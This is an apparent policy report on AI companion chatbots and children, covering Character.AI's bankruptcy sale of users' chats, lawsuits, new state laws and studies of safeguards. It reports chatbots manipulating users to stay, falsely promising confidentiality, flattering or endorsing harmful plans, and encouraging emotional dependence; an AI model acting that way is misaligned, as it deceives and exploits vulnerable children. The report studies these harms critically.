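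The chief executive of Character Technologies told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company by October 2026. The company points to the protections it has added. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called its changes "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". Earlier in 2026 the company outlined measures to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to support. These steps came after the events in most of the lawsuits, so they don't rebut the claim that the earlier product was unsafe, and they aren't an admission that it was.

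### OpenAI and the federal inquiry

OpenAI faces similar lawsuits over its assistant, ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, most about adults.

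Both sides' main claims in the Raine case could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still, in other messages, lead a boy to prefer talking to it over talking to people. The number of referrals doesn't show how the rest of the conversation affected his trust in other people.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. The commission asked how the companies test for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. It issued the orders under a power to study industries, so they don't imply that the companies broke the law. The companies have records that researchers lack. If they reported how many minors talk to companions for hours a night, and how often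 a companion pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, the commission could link survey data on how often minors use companions to the chatbot behaviour described in lawsuits.

### When confidences become an asset

The manipulation in earlier experiments used a child's trust to change what she did, such as getting her to stay online or open a forbidden box. Character.AI's bankruptcy exposed a second way to exploit trust. Once a child has confided in a companion, the company has a record of what she said, which it can use or sell without influencing her any further.

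Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that chief executive Colin Adams, in a sworn declaration, cited legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about litigation. The company had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Users spent about two hours a day on the platform, according to its filings.

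American bankruptcy law allows a company to sell its assets with the court's approval, usually to pay its creditors. Here the assets included the app, the models and the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains that each chat is linked to a user's profile and IP address, which can reveal roughly where the user is. Users whom the company had flagged also had risk scores, so a buyer would receive the company's own estimate of which users were at risk along with their chats. A buyer could use that information to protect vulnerable teenagers or to target them.

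Some chatbots had told users that their conversations were confidential. In a test by two consumer groups, a "therapist" character said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, found that a chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" when users asked whether their conversations were private. The trustee also called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous", Smalley reports. Parts of the policy said that the company might disclose personal information and could transfer it if the company were sold, but another part said, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

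Someone at the company need not have written that promise, because real therapists promise confidentiality and a language model playing one is likely to do the same. But the promise couldn't delete a chat or bind a future owner of the servers. A friend who promises secrecy usually controls whether the secret gets out and risks the friendship by telling, while the character had no such control and nothing to lose. The records don't show how many children heard such a promise, or whether they would have kept quiet without it. Some younger children might not have asked about confidentiality, since children under about 11 in the tracking studies paid little attention to where information goes.

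The chats had commercial value before the bankruptcy, too. Jones notes that, according to its documentation, the company trains its models on users' interactions. Kentucky alleges that the company trained on minors' emotional disclosures, concealed this, and did not get the verified parental consent that federal law requires for children under 13. If so, a child who described a panic attack to a character was also supplying unpaid training material. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

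### The fight over the sale

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. These included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and a ban on training models with chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). In November the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users. The states had pressed for one, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

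The first bidder for the app did little to calm them. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, one day before Character Technologies chose it to open the bidding with $10 million. The company asked the court to keep its financial backer's name secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved the opening bid on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

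The coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, objected that the contract would let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and pass the chats on to someone else. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising companies and data brokers might exploit the chats. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was somewhat less alarmed about the policy. She told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by it but could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive. Which view is right depends on the terms the judge approves, which a 13-year-old signing up to talk to a cartoon character could hardly have predicted.

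Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character Technologies' statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, which excludes the app and the chats. Character Technologies denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would run the platform and the chats would move with it so that users could keep their characters and histories.

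It also said that the buyer would not get under-18s' accounts or the associated data. This was a large part of what the states had asked for, and the sale still went ahead. The winning bid included more than twice as much cash as the opening one. Competition between bidders probably explains most of the increase, and the children's accounts may have been worth little to a platform that no longer let children chat freely. Still, the sale suggests that a company can find a buyer for a companion app without including what children told the app.

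The exclusion depends on knowing which users were children. The 2.1 million accounts are those registered to minors, and the attorneys general warned in October that the company might have recorded other minors as adults. They also wanted to protect chats that users who are now adults wrote as minors. If a girl told a "therapist" character about her eating when she was 15 and has since turned 18, her account, including those chats, might count as an adult's.

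Removing the chats would not necessarily remove what the models learned from them. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that the FTC has made companies, including one behind a weight-loss programme for children, destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude both the sensitive chats and the models trained on them from the sale. The company's announcement lists the AI models among the assets Smirks and Pangs will receive, and includes no promise to delete the children's accounts that aren't transferred. The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

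## Safeguards in how the machine speaks and behaves

Future operators of Character.AI will have to follow new state laws on how a companion may talk to a child. The laws cover whether the companion discloses that it is a machine, lets the child leave, flirts with the child, or refers the child to someone who can help. Legislators passed most of these rules before anyone had tested them. JCOTS acknowledges the risk of "untested policy solutions" but still recommends legislation, partly because social media policy fell so far behind the products.

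### What the laws require

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that some general chatbots probably fit this definition too. The law exempts most smart speakers, but not those whose output is likely to stir a user's emotions. The law therefore probably covers a toy that says it will be sad when a child leaves.

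If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say that it is AI. It must also have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users in danger to a crisis service. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell her that she is talking to AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind her at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that she should take a break.

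JCOTS counted 16 states that passed chatbot laws from January through July 2026, and several used SB 243 as a model. Washington and Oregon have stronger rules against manipulative engagement than SB 243, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Oregon's law also bars companions from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

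California then passed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The year before, the governor had vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or talk to them sexually, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Adam's Law lets companies offer companions to children but lists what the companions may not say. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

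GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which gives the full text, requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour. This wording allows for the unpredictability of language models, but it leaves courts to decide how often a companion can behave in these ways before the company has broken the law.

### Telling a child what a machine lacks

Adam's Law requires notices, in language suited to the child's age, that the child is talking to AI, and these must be repeated periodically during long conversations. It also forbids companions from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. An earlier draft covered claims to be sentient, conscious or human but did not mention emotion. The addition matters because a toy like Miko 3 can say that it will feel "very sad" without claiming to be conscious.

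van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, tested this kind of information on 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which made small talk, played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained that the robot lacked human abilities such as intelligence, emotion and self-awareness. After the story, for example, she said, "The story that Nao just told you has been put into Nao's computer beforehand." The other children heard unrelated facts of the same length, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. The robot said exactly the same things to both groups.

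| Average rating (1 to 5) | Told what the robot lacked | Told unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot seems alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Robot has human qualities | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Robot is similar to the child | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations greatly changed what children thought the robot was, but changed their relationship with it much less. Trust fell by 0.44 points, a medium-sized effect, but remained high. The trust questions were about the robot's honesty and good intentions, so they measured social trust more than belief in the facts it gave. Trust ratings also varied much more in the informed group, which suggests some children lost a lot of trust while others lost hardly any.

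The small drop in closeness could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real drop of nearly 0.4 points, almost as large as the drop in trust.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern when adolescents read chats in a relational or transparent style. The style affected closeness much more than trust. One explanation is that the transparent chatbot in their study also lost its affectionate lines, while van Straten's robot kept its friendly script and an adult did the explaining. If so, how a machine talks may affect closeness more than knowing that it has no feelings. In another experiment, a robot told children aged 8 to 10 about its own limits, and they felt less close to it and trusted it less. This fits the explanation, but the robot's statement also gave the children new information, which could itself have made them feel less close.

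Van Straten and colleagues discuss three earlier studies in which showing or telling children that a robot was a programmed machine barely changed how they saw it. In one, children watched someone program the robot and still thought it had feelings and free will. Children can accept that people built a machine and still believe it has a mind, so a companion that says "I can't feel sad or miss you" may correct that belief better than one that says "I am an AI".

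This result may not apply to the law, mainly because the children heard explanations so often, roughly once every 50 seconds. The explanations also came from an adult whom the researchers had chosen partly because children would find her more credible than the robot. Under SB 243, a child might read one line of text every three hours. The experiment shows that information about a machine's limits can lower trust, but it provides little evidence about whether an occasional notice will.

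### Sounding less sure

Confident answers raise a child's trust in a chatbot even when they are wrong, yet neither of California's laws limits how confident a chatbot may sound. A company could warn users that its chatbot makes mistakes, or have the chatbot express doubt in its answers.

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with Maddox, a cartoon fox that gave hints. Some of them saw a pop-up three times that said "Maddox can make mistakes" and told them to think critically about its guidance. The others saw a pop-up asking them to read Maddox's messages carefully. Both groups had the same hints, which contained no mistakes.

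Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups made similar numbers of errors and took about the same time. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made pupils more reflective, so they asked for more hints to check the ones they had. But the extra hints came from the same fox, and a child who responds to doubts about a chatbot by asking it more questions may end up relying on it more. The experiment also could not show whether the warning helped pupils catch the fox's mistakes, because the fox made none.

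*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that made mistakes. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter replies helped them notice logical errors. The study was a quasi-experiment, which generally gives weaker evidence about causes than a fully randomised experiment.

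It is probably not evidence about children either. The abstract calls the participants only "learners". The same team recruited 177 college students and adult learners for its previous study of chatbot errors, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology.

A chatbot that always sounds unsure also doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a child believes them all. If constant hedging makes her reject three answers in ten at random, she accepts 7 wrong answers instead of 10, but only 63 right ones instead of 90.

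Now suppose the chatbot hedges on 8 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, and the child rejects half of the answers it hedges on. She then accepts 6 wrong answers and 85 right ones. Hedging helps far more when it is calibrated, but the developer then needs a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible.

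Children may still prefer a chatbot that never expresses doubt. In the experiments with human speakers, young children sided with the confident ones, and even 8-year-olds gave speakers no measurable credit for justified doubt. The young designers in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* said that a chatbot's confidence should match its accuracy and that a trustworthy chatbot admits its mistakes, but most groups set their own chatbots' confidence high. A company that makes its companion admit uncertainty may therefore lose some users to a rival chatbot that sounds certain.

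Hedging could still work as a safeguard, since its purpose is to get children to check answers, and a child can like a hesitant chatbot less and still do that. To test whether hedging prompts checking, researchers could have a chatbot give children aged 6 to 12 some wrong answers, sometimes hedging only the answers more likely to be wrong and sometimes hedging every answer.

### Breaks and goodbyes

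States disagree about how often a child needs a reminder, and there is no trial evidence to settle it.

| Law or proposal | Status | Reminders and time limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | In force since January 2026 | AI notice and break reminder at least every three hours for known minors |
| HB 2225 (Washington) | Takes effect January 2027 | Reminders every hour for minors |
| Adam's Law (California) | Most duties begin July 2027 | Periodic AI notices and usage reminders; by default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
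| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed by the House only, as of August 2026 | Break reminder for minors after three hours |
| JCOTS proposal (Virginia) | Recommendation | Break reminder for all users every two hours |

Character.AI's users spent about two hours a day on the platform, so a typical user might never have seen the reminder that SB 243 requires every three hours. An hourly reminder would reach many more children, but it could interrupt them more often than they will tolerate.

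Adam's Law relies more on time limits than on reminders. A child can't ignore a limit, but she can move to another company's app, because the two-hour total counts only time spent on one operator's chatbots. Two hours may also be too long to prevent a companion's other safeguards from failing, as the teddy bear Kumma's did in conversations of an hour or less.

California law also appears to require no break reminders for children from January through June 2027. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January, but the duties that replace them don't begin until 1 July. The crisis protocol stays in force, as does the duty to identify a chatbot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human.

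Better evidence supports banning messages that discourage users from leaving. Adam's Law forbids companions from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often, and JCOTS recommends a "friction-free exit" for users of every age. In the goodbye experiment, which in effect tested such a rule, adults left much sooner after a neutral reply than after a manipulative one.

However, the most effective reply may be the hardest one to ban. "Please don't leave, I need you!" plainly discourages a child from taking a break, but "I want to say one more thing" only makes her curious, and a company could argue that it is ordinary conversation. Adam's Law also bans dark patterns, but only in the safety features and controls it requires, so that ban probably wouldn't cover this reply either. A clearer rule would require a companion to answer a child's goodbye with a goodbye, without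 adding a question or new topic. Testers could check this automatically.

### Romance, secrets and flattery

Adam's Law bars a companion from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, and from claiming to understand her because of a special relationship. The companion may not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support, or ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of the friendship. Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don't Forget I'm Not a Human* (2026), which compared the first three West Coast laws before California passed Adam's Law, credits Washington's with the most detailed list of banned manipulative behaviours.

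No experiment has measured how much these bans protect children, but the case for them does not depend on one, because hardly anyone thinks a romance with a chatbot does a 12-year-old enough good to justify the risk. Evidence is more useful for checking whether the bans work as intended, for example whether a persona still flirts after an hour of conversation, or whether children who lose one romantic character find another in an app with fewer rules.

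The law's rules on secrecy forbid a companion to tell a child to hide her use of it, to get around parental controls or to keep health and safety worries from a suitable adult. They don't mention promises of confidentiality, like the one that Character.AI's "therapist" made. Other parts of the law bar a company from selling a child's personal information from her chats, which makes such a promise slightly less false. But the company may still keep the chats, and a parent may hear about some of what they contain. A simple addition to the law would forbid companions to promise a child more privacy than the company gives her.

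Flattery is harder to define. The June draft of Adam's Law targeted "sycophantic" replies, meaning those that validate a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement. The final version bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This makes enforcement easier, since a prosecutor can judge praise from a transcript without proving why the chatbot gave it. But the ban may miss agreement that comes without praise, such as when a companion supports a user's plan to leave school.

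The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study of sycophancy in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49% more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to repair it. Users also trusted sycophantic systems more. These findings support limiting agreement as well as praise, although the study concerns sycophancy in general, not a companion's effect on a child.

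Adam's Law relies partly on independent audits to check whether companies follow these rules. The first are due by January 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million a year are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's app and business sold for a little over $32 million, so companion companies of its size probably won't be audited for years. They must still assess the risks themselves, and prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

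### Signs of a crisis

Crisis referral is the most common safeguard in these laws. SB 243 requires it for users of any age, and Washington adds a protocol for signs of eating disorders. Adam's Law goes further when a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of harming herself. The company must either give her a direct way to reach a crisis line or notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, unless notifying the parent could put her in serious danger. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them offer the crisis line instead. They have to try to notify a parent only once they know that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations.

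Australia's regulator found that some companions lacked this safeguard, but its evidence does not show that the safeguard works. OpenAI's own account of the Raine case suggests that even frequent referrals do not always work. A child who has seen the same hotline number 50 times may have stopped reading it. The companion may also undermine its referral if it keeps offering sympathy that the child finds easier to accept than help from a stranger on the phone.

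From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many referrals they made. That figure would rise if more children were in danger, if detection improved or if the system mistook more jokes for signs of danger. It also won't measure whether anyone called. Companies could learn more by randomly giving children different kinds of referral, such as a phone number, a button that starts the call or an offer to help write a message to an adult they trust. Every child would be offered a way to get help, and the company could count how many children used each kind.

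### Three objections

Children may stop paying attention to a notice that keeps reappearing. The pupils in Tokyo did respond to a pop-up they saw three times, and the children in van Straten's study remembered what the experimenter had told them. But both studies were short, so they don't show whether children would still pay attention after a hundred repetitions. JCOTS suggests a label that stays visible throughout the chat, which avoids interruptions, but children may stop noticing it even sooner. Noticing is also not enough, since the adults who knew that a chatbot was promoting products still chose them. From 2028, companies must test whether children can find and use the safety features required by Adam's Law. These tests are useful but don't measure whether a notice changes whom children trust.

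Reminding a lonely child that a chatbot isn't a person may also hurt the child. In 10 of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children used chatbots as a safe, non-judgmental place to test social and emotional limits, and some felt able to talk about their mental health. A girl who has just typed that nobody likes her might take "Remember, I'm not a person" as another rejection. Van Straten's results are only mildly reassuring, because those children had known the robot for 12 minutes and the researchers did not select them for loneliness. Nobody seems to have measured how a lonely child feels after such a reminder. Until someone does, companies could reduce the risk by showing reminders at the start of a session and not while a child is sharing something painful, when the child needs a kind answer and a way to reach a person.

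The remaining objection is that a less warm chatbot may be less helpful. Adolescents did rate the transparent chatbot as slightly less helpful than the relational one, though still helpful. But van Straten concludes in *Children and robots* (University of Amsterdam, 2021) that children may see robots as potential friends even when they know the robots' limits, so they may be able to get the benefits of friendship without being deceived. And Ibrahim and colleagues found that training chatbots to be warmer made them less accurate.

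The law still allows a companion to say kind things such as "That sounds like a horrible day", because the companion isn't claiming to feel anything or breaking any of the other rules above. But the ban on encouraging a child to rely on a companion for emotional support might lead a cautious company to stop its companion from discussing feelings at all. For the children who told Internet Matters that they had nobody else to talk to, that could be worse than a companion that comforts them and also helps them find someone to talk to.

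### Ranking the safeguards

The table groups the safeguards by who took part in the tests and lists those with the strongest evidence first in each group. The goodbye experiment is below the two studies of children only because of its participants' age. It was larger and closer to real use than either of them.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested on children** | | |
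| Saying that the machine lacks thoughts and feelings | Children aged 8 to 9 trusted a robot less (van Straten and colleagues) | An adult gave 14 explanations in 12 minutes |
| Warning that it can make mistakes | Pupils aged 12 to 13 asked for more hints (Nagashima and colleagues) | The tutor made no mistakes for them to catch |
| **Tested on adults** | | |
| Letting users leave without pressure | Adults left sooner after a neutral goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Children may react differently |
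| Expressing uncertainty | Learners, probably adults, adopted fewer wrong answers (Li and colleagues) | Mixed effects on learning |
| **Untested as safeguards** | | |
| Limiting flattery and agreement | Sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right | No trial of a limit on either |
| Crisis referrals | Product tests and company answers show where they are missing | No measure of whether children use them |
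| Bans on romance and secrecy | Product tests and court records show the behaviour | No measure of whether the bans work |
| Break reminders and time limits | None | Intervals range from one hour to three without a trial behind them |

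## Safeguards around the child: teaching, parents and age limits

Companies that ignore the rules on how AI companions may speak can still reach children. Adults can also try to protect children by teaching them how companions work, supervising their use or keeping companions away from them. Researchers have run several studies of teaching, but very few of supervision or age limits.

### Children who build their own AI

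*How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change* (Druga and Ko, 2021) reports on a four-week study of 52 children aged 7 to 12 in after-school programmes. The children interacted with Amazon's Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo, then trained programs of their own. In one activity they typed in examples of funny and serious messages until the computer could sort new ones. In another they showed it pictures of hands until it recognised rock, paper and scissors, adding more when it failed.

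Before and after the course, the children placed stickers to show what they believed about the devices. Afterwards, more of them doubted that a device would remember them. Fewer called the devices friendly, but that change (*p* = 0.017) missed the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several questions. The researchers saw no change in whether children thought the devices told the truth. One eight-year-old said that Jibo was "programmed to always tell the truth", and for a child who believes that, learning that people program the machine is a reason to trust it.

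Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues held two online classes for children aged 11 to 17 and their parents (*What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, 2022). On the first day the families programmed Alexa to calculate a carbon footprint, and on the second they discussed how technology affects society. Afterwards, the participants saw conversational agents as more like friends and less like co-workers. Between the end of the first day and the end of the second, the children also became slightly more confident that agents give correct information.

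In *Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022), participants said in about a quarter of their written answers that programming had changed their trust. They most often attributed the change to learning where the agent gets its information. None of their explanations mentioned whether the agent had good intentions, which a companion's warmth imitates.

Other lessons have lowered trust. *Learning Affects Trust* cites a course by DiPaola in which children trusted robots less after learning how robots affect society. In van Straten's experiment, children trusted a robot less after an adult explained what it lacked. Perhaps explaining a machine's limits makes children more cautious, while building one makes them more comfortable with it. Age may also matter. After preschoolers trained social robots in *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the younger children saw robots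 as toys smarter than themselves, while the older ones saw them more as people less smart than themselves.

Neither Druga and Ko nor Van Brummelen's team had a comparison group, so some of the changes may have come from time with the devices rather than from the teaching. Both studies also asked only for opinions and did not measure how the children later used a chatbot.

### Lessons followed by a test

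Two recent trials did measure behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

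Pupils who attended the workshop used the incomplete questions less often than those who didn't (51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7%). When they used one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2%, compared with 27.9%). Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, and the analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

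The pupils' opinions of AI barely changed, and what they said about it did not predict how they used it. The earlier workshops measured only opinions, so they may have missed changes in behaviour, or recorded changes in opinion that did not affect how pupils used AI.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a smaller but randomised trial with 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four.

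| | Read about ChatGPT's limits | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small drop in accepting wrong advice could easily be chance, but the rise in rejecting correct advice probably was not. If both estimates are accurate, the text made students reject about five correct answers for every two wrong ones it helped them avoid. A chatbot that hedges every answer creates the same problem, because a general warning doesn't help students identify which answers to doubt.

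In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, adults who saw a short animation about using ChatGPT for health questions trusted it less than a control group did (2.58 against 3.17). That is an improvement only if they became warier of its bad answers than of its good ones, and a trial that measures only overall trust can't show whether they did.

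### Whether knowledge protects

Most of the Swedish children who chose between ChatGPT and a parent knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, yet they took most of their factual questions to it. The children in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also knew this but were far more cautious. Twelve children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game with an AI helper whose suggestions were partly wrong. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the faulty suggestion, five questioned it, three looked for evidence and two made no choice.

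The game made it easy to check the AI's suggestions. Each child read a card with the relevant facts and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. The game then prompted the child to accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence. A child who asks a chatbot about a rash or a friend's silence has no card of facts to check the answer against. Knowing that some answers are wrong may help her only if she can also find out which ones.

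Software could provide a safeguard. The chatbot builder in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* had a button that sent each reply to another model for checking, and a bar that showed the model's confidence separately from how sure it sounded. The same paper cites research by Hoehl and colleagues in which older children were less likely than younger ones to see machines as human, but more likely to trust information from machines.

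Knowing what a chatbot is probably does even less to keep social trust from being exploited. Earlier research cited in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that people can become emotionally attached to a companion even when they understand that it is artificial. In *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), which analyses teenagers' accounts of using AI, one teenager recognised that "it's just artificial connection" and that it was like "talking to a mirror", but only after repeatedly going to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support and feeling appreciated.

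None of these trials taught children about companions' emotional tactics. Clerc and colleagues say their workshop did not cover recognising sycophancy or deciding when not to use AI at all, which are probably the skills companion users need most. Teachers could explain to one class why a companion says "I want to say one more thing", and researchers could then measure whether those pupils leave a chat sooner than pupils who had a different lesson.

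### What parents can see

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (2026), in *AI Chatbots: What Parents Should Know*, tells parents that AI companions "are not safe for children" and urges them to strongly consider restricting or removing access. It also advises parents to talk openly about the risks and benefits, use AI tools with their child, set limits and monitor what the child does online. It says teenagers with depression or other mental health problems need closer supervision.

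The fact sheet's recommendations are professional judgement, and it cites no trials of any of them. Using AI together is unlikely to work with a 15-year-old, but it has a little indirect support for younger children from the storytelling study, in which most of the 5- and 6-year-olds who wanted to play with the chatbot again wanted a parent there too.

Parents of older children depend more on software that limits use, shows them transcripts or alerts them to danger. There is little independent evidence on whether these alerts are sent when they should be. The toy Bondu flagged a tester's talk of self-harm for a parent but did not flag its own unsafe guidance in the next exchange. A parent who received only the first alert might reasonably have assumed that nothing else was wrong.

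False alarms, the opposite problem, can be common even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 teenagers who use a chatbot are in danger in a given month, and that the software detects 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it sends 495 false alerts, and only about 15% of all alerts are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises that share to 48%. Lawmakers who require alerts should therefore require companies to publish both error rates, which some companion companies have not recorded.

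A false alert also takes away some of the teenager's privacy. A girl who is working out whether she is gay, or whose father drinks, may have good reasons to keep a conversation from her parents. Teenagers who expect a parent to read their chats may say less or move to an app that the parent doesn't know about, and then nobody would see the warning signs.

How closely parents supervise could depend on the child's age and how serious the risk is. It makes sense for parents to see full transcripts from a 6-year-old's talking toy. For a 15-year-old, parents could see how long she spends on an app and receive alerts only about serious danger, and she should know in advance what would trigger one. Any such system also needs an exception, like the one in Adam's Law, for children who could be in danger at home.

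### Keeping children out

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025, after families sued. It still had at least 2 million child users when it went bankrupt in October 2026. It is unclear how many of the children gave up companions, moved to another app or kept chatting on accounts that recorded them as adults.

Several governments want to make age limits compulsory. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and fine them up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still had to go to the governor. In the US Senate, the proposed GUARD Act would also bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages.

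Other proposals would let minors use companions but regulate what the companions do. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes one that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another, the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers safety, privacy and tools for parents.

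The House of Representatives passed a broader package on children's online safety in June 2026, but the package differs from the Senate's versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals covering chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

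| Measure | Who would lose access to what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's policy | Under-18s, to open-ended chat | In place since 2025 |
| New York's S 9051 | Under-18s, to companion chatbots | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |
| GUARD Act (US) | Under-18s, to AI companions | Introduced in the Senate in October 2025 |
| Australia's industry codes | Under-18s, to sexual or self-harm material from companions | In force since March 2026 |
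| UK plan | Under-16s, to social media | Expected in 2027 |
| Campaigners' request on AI toys | Everyone, to chatbot toys on Amazon and eBay until independent tests show they are safe | Neither company has agreed |

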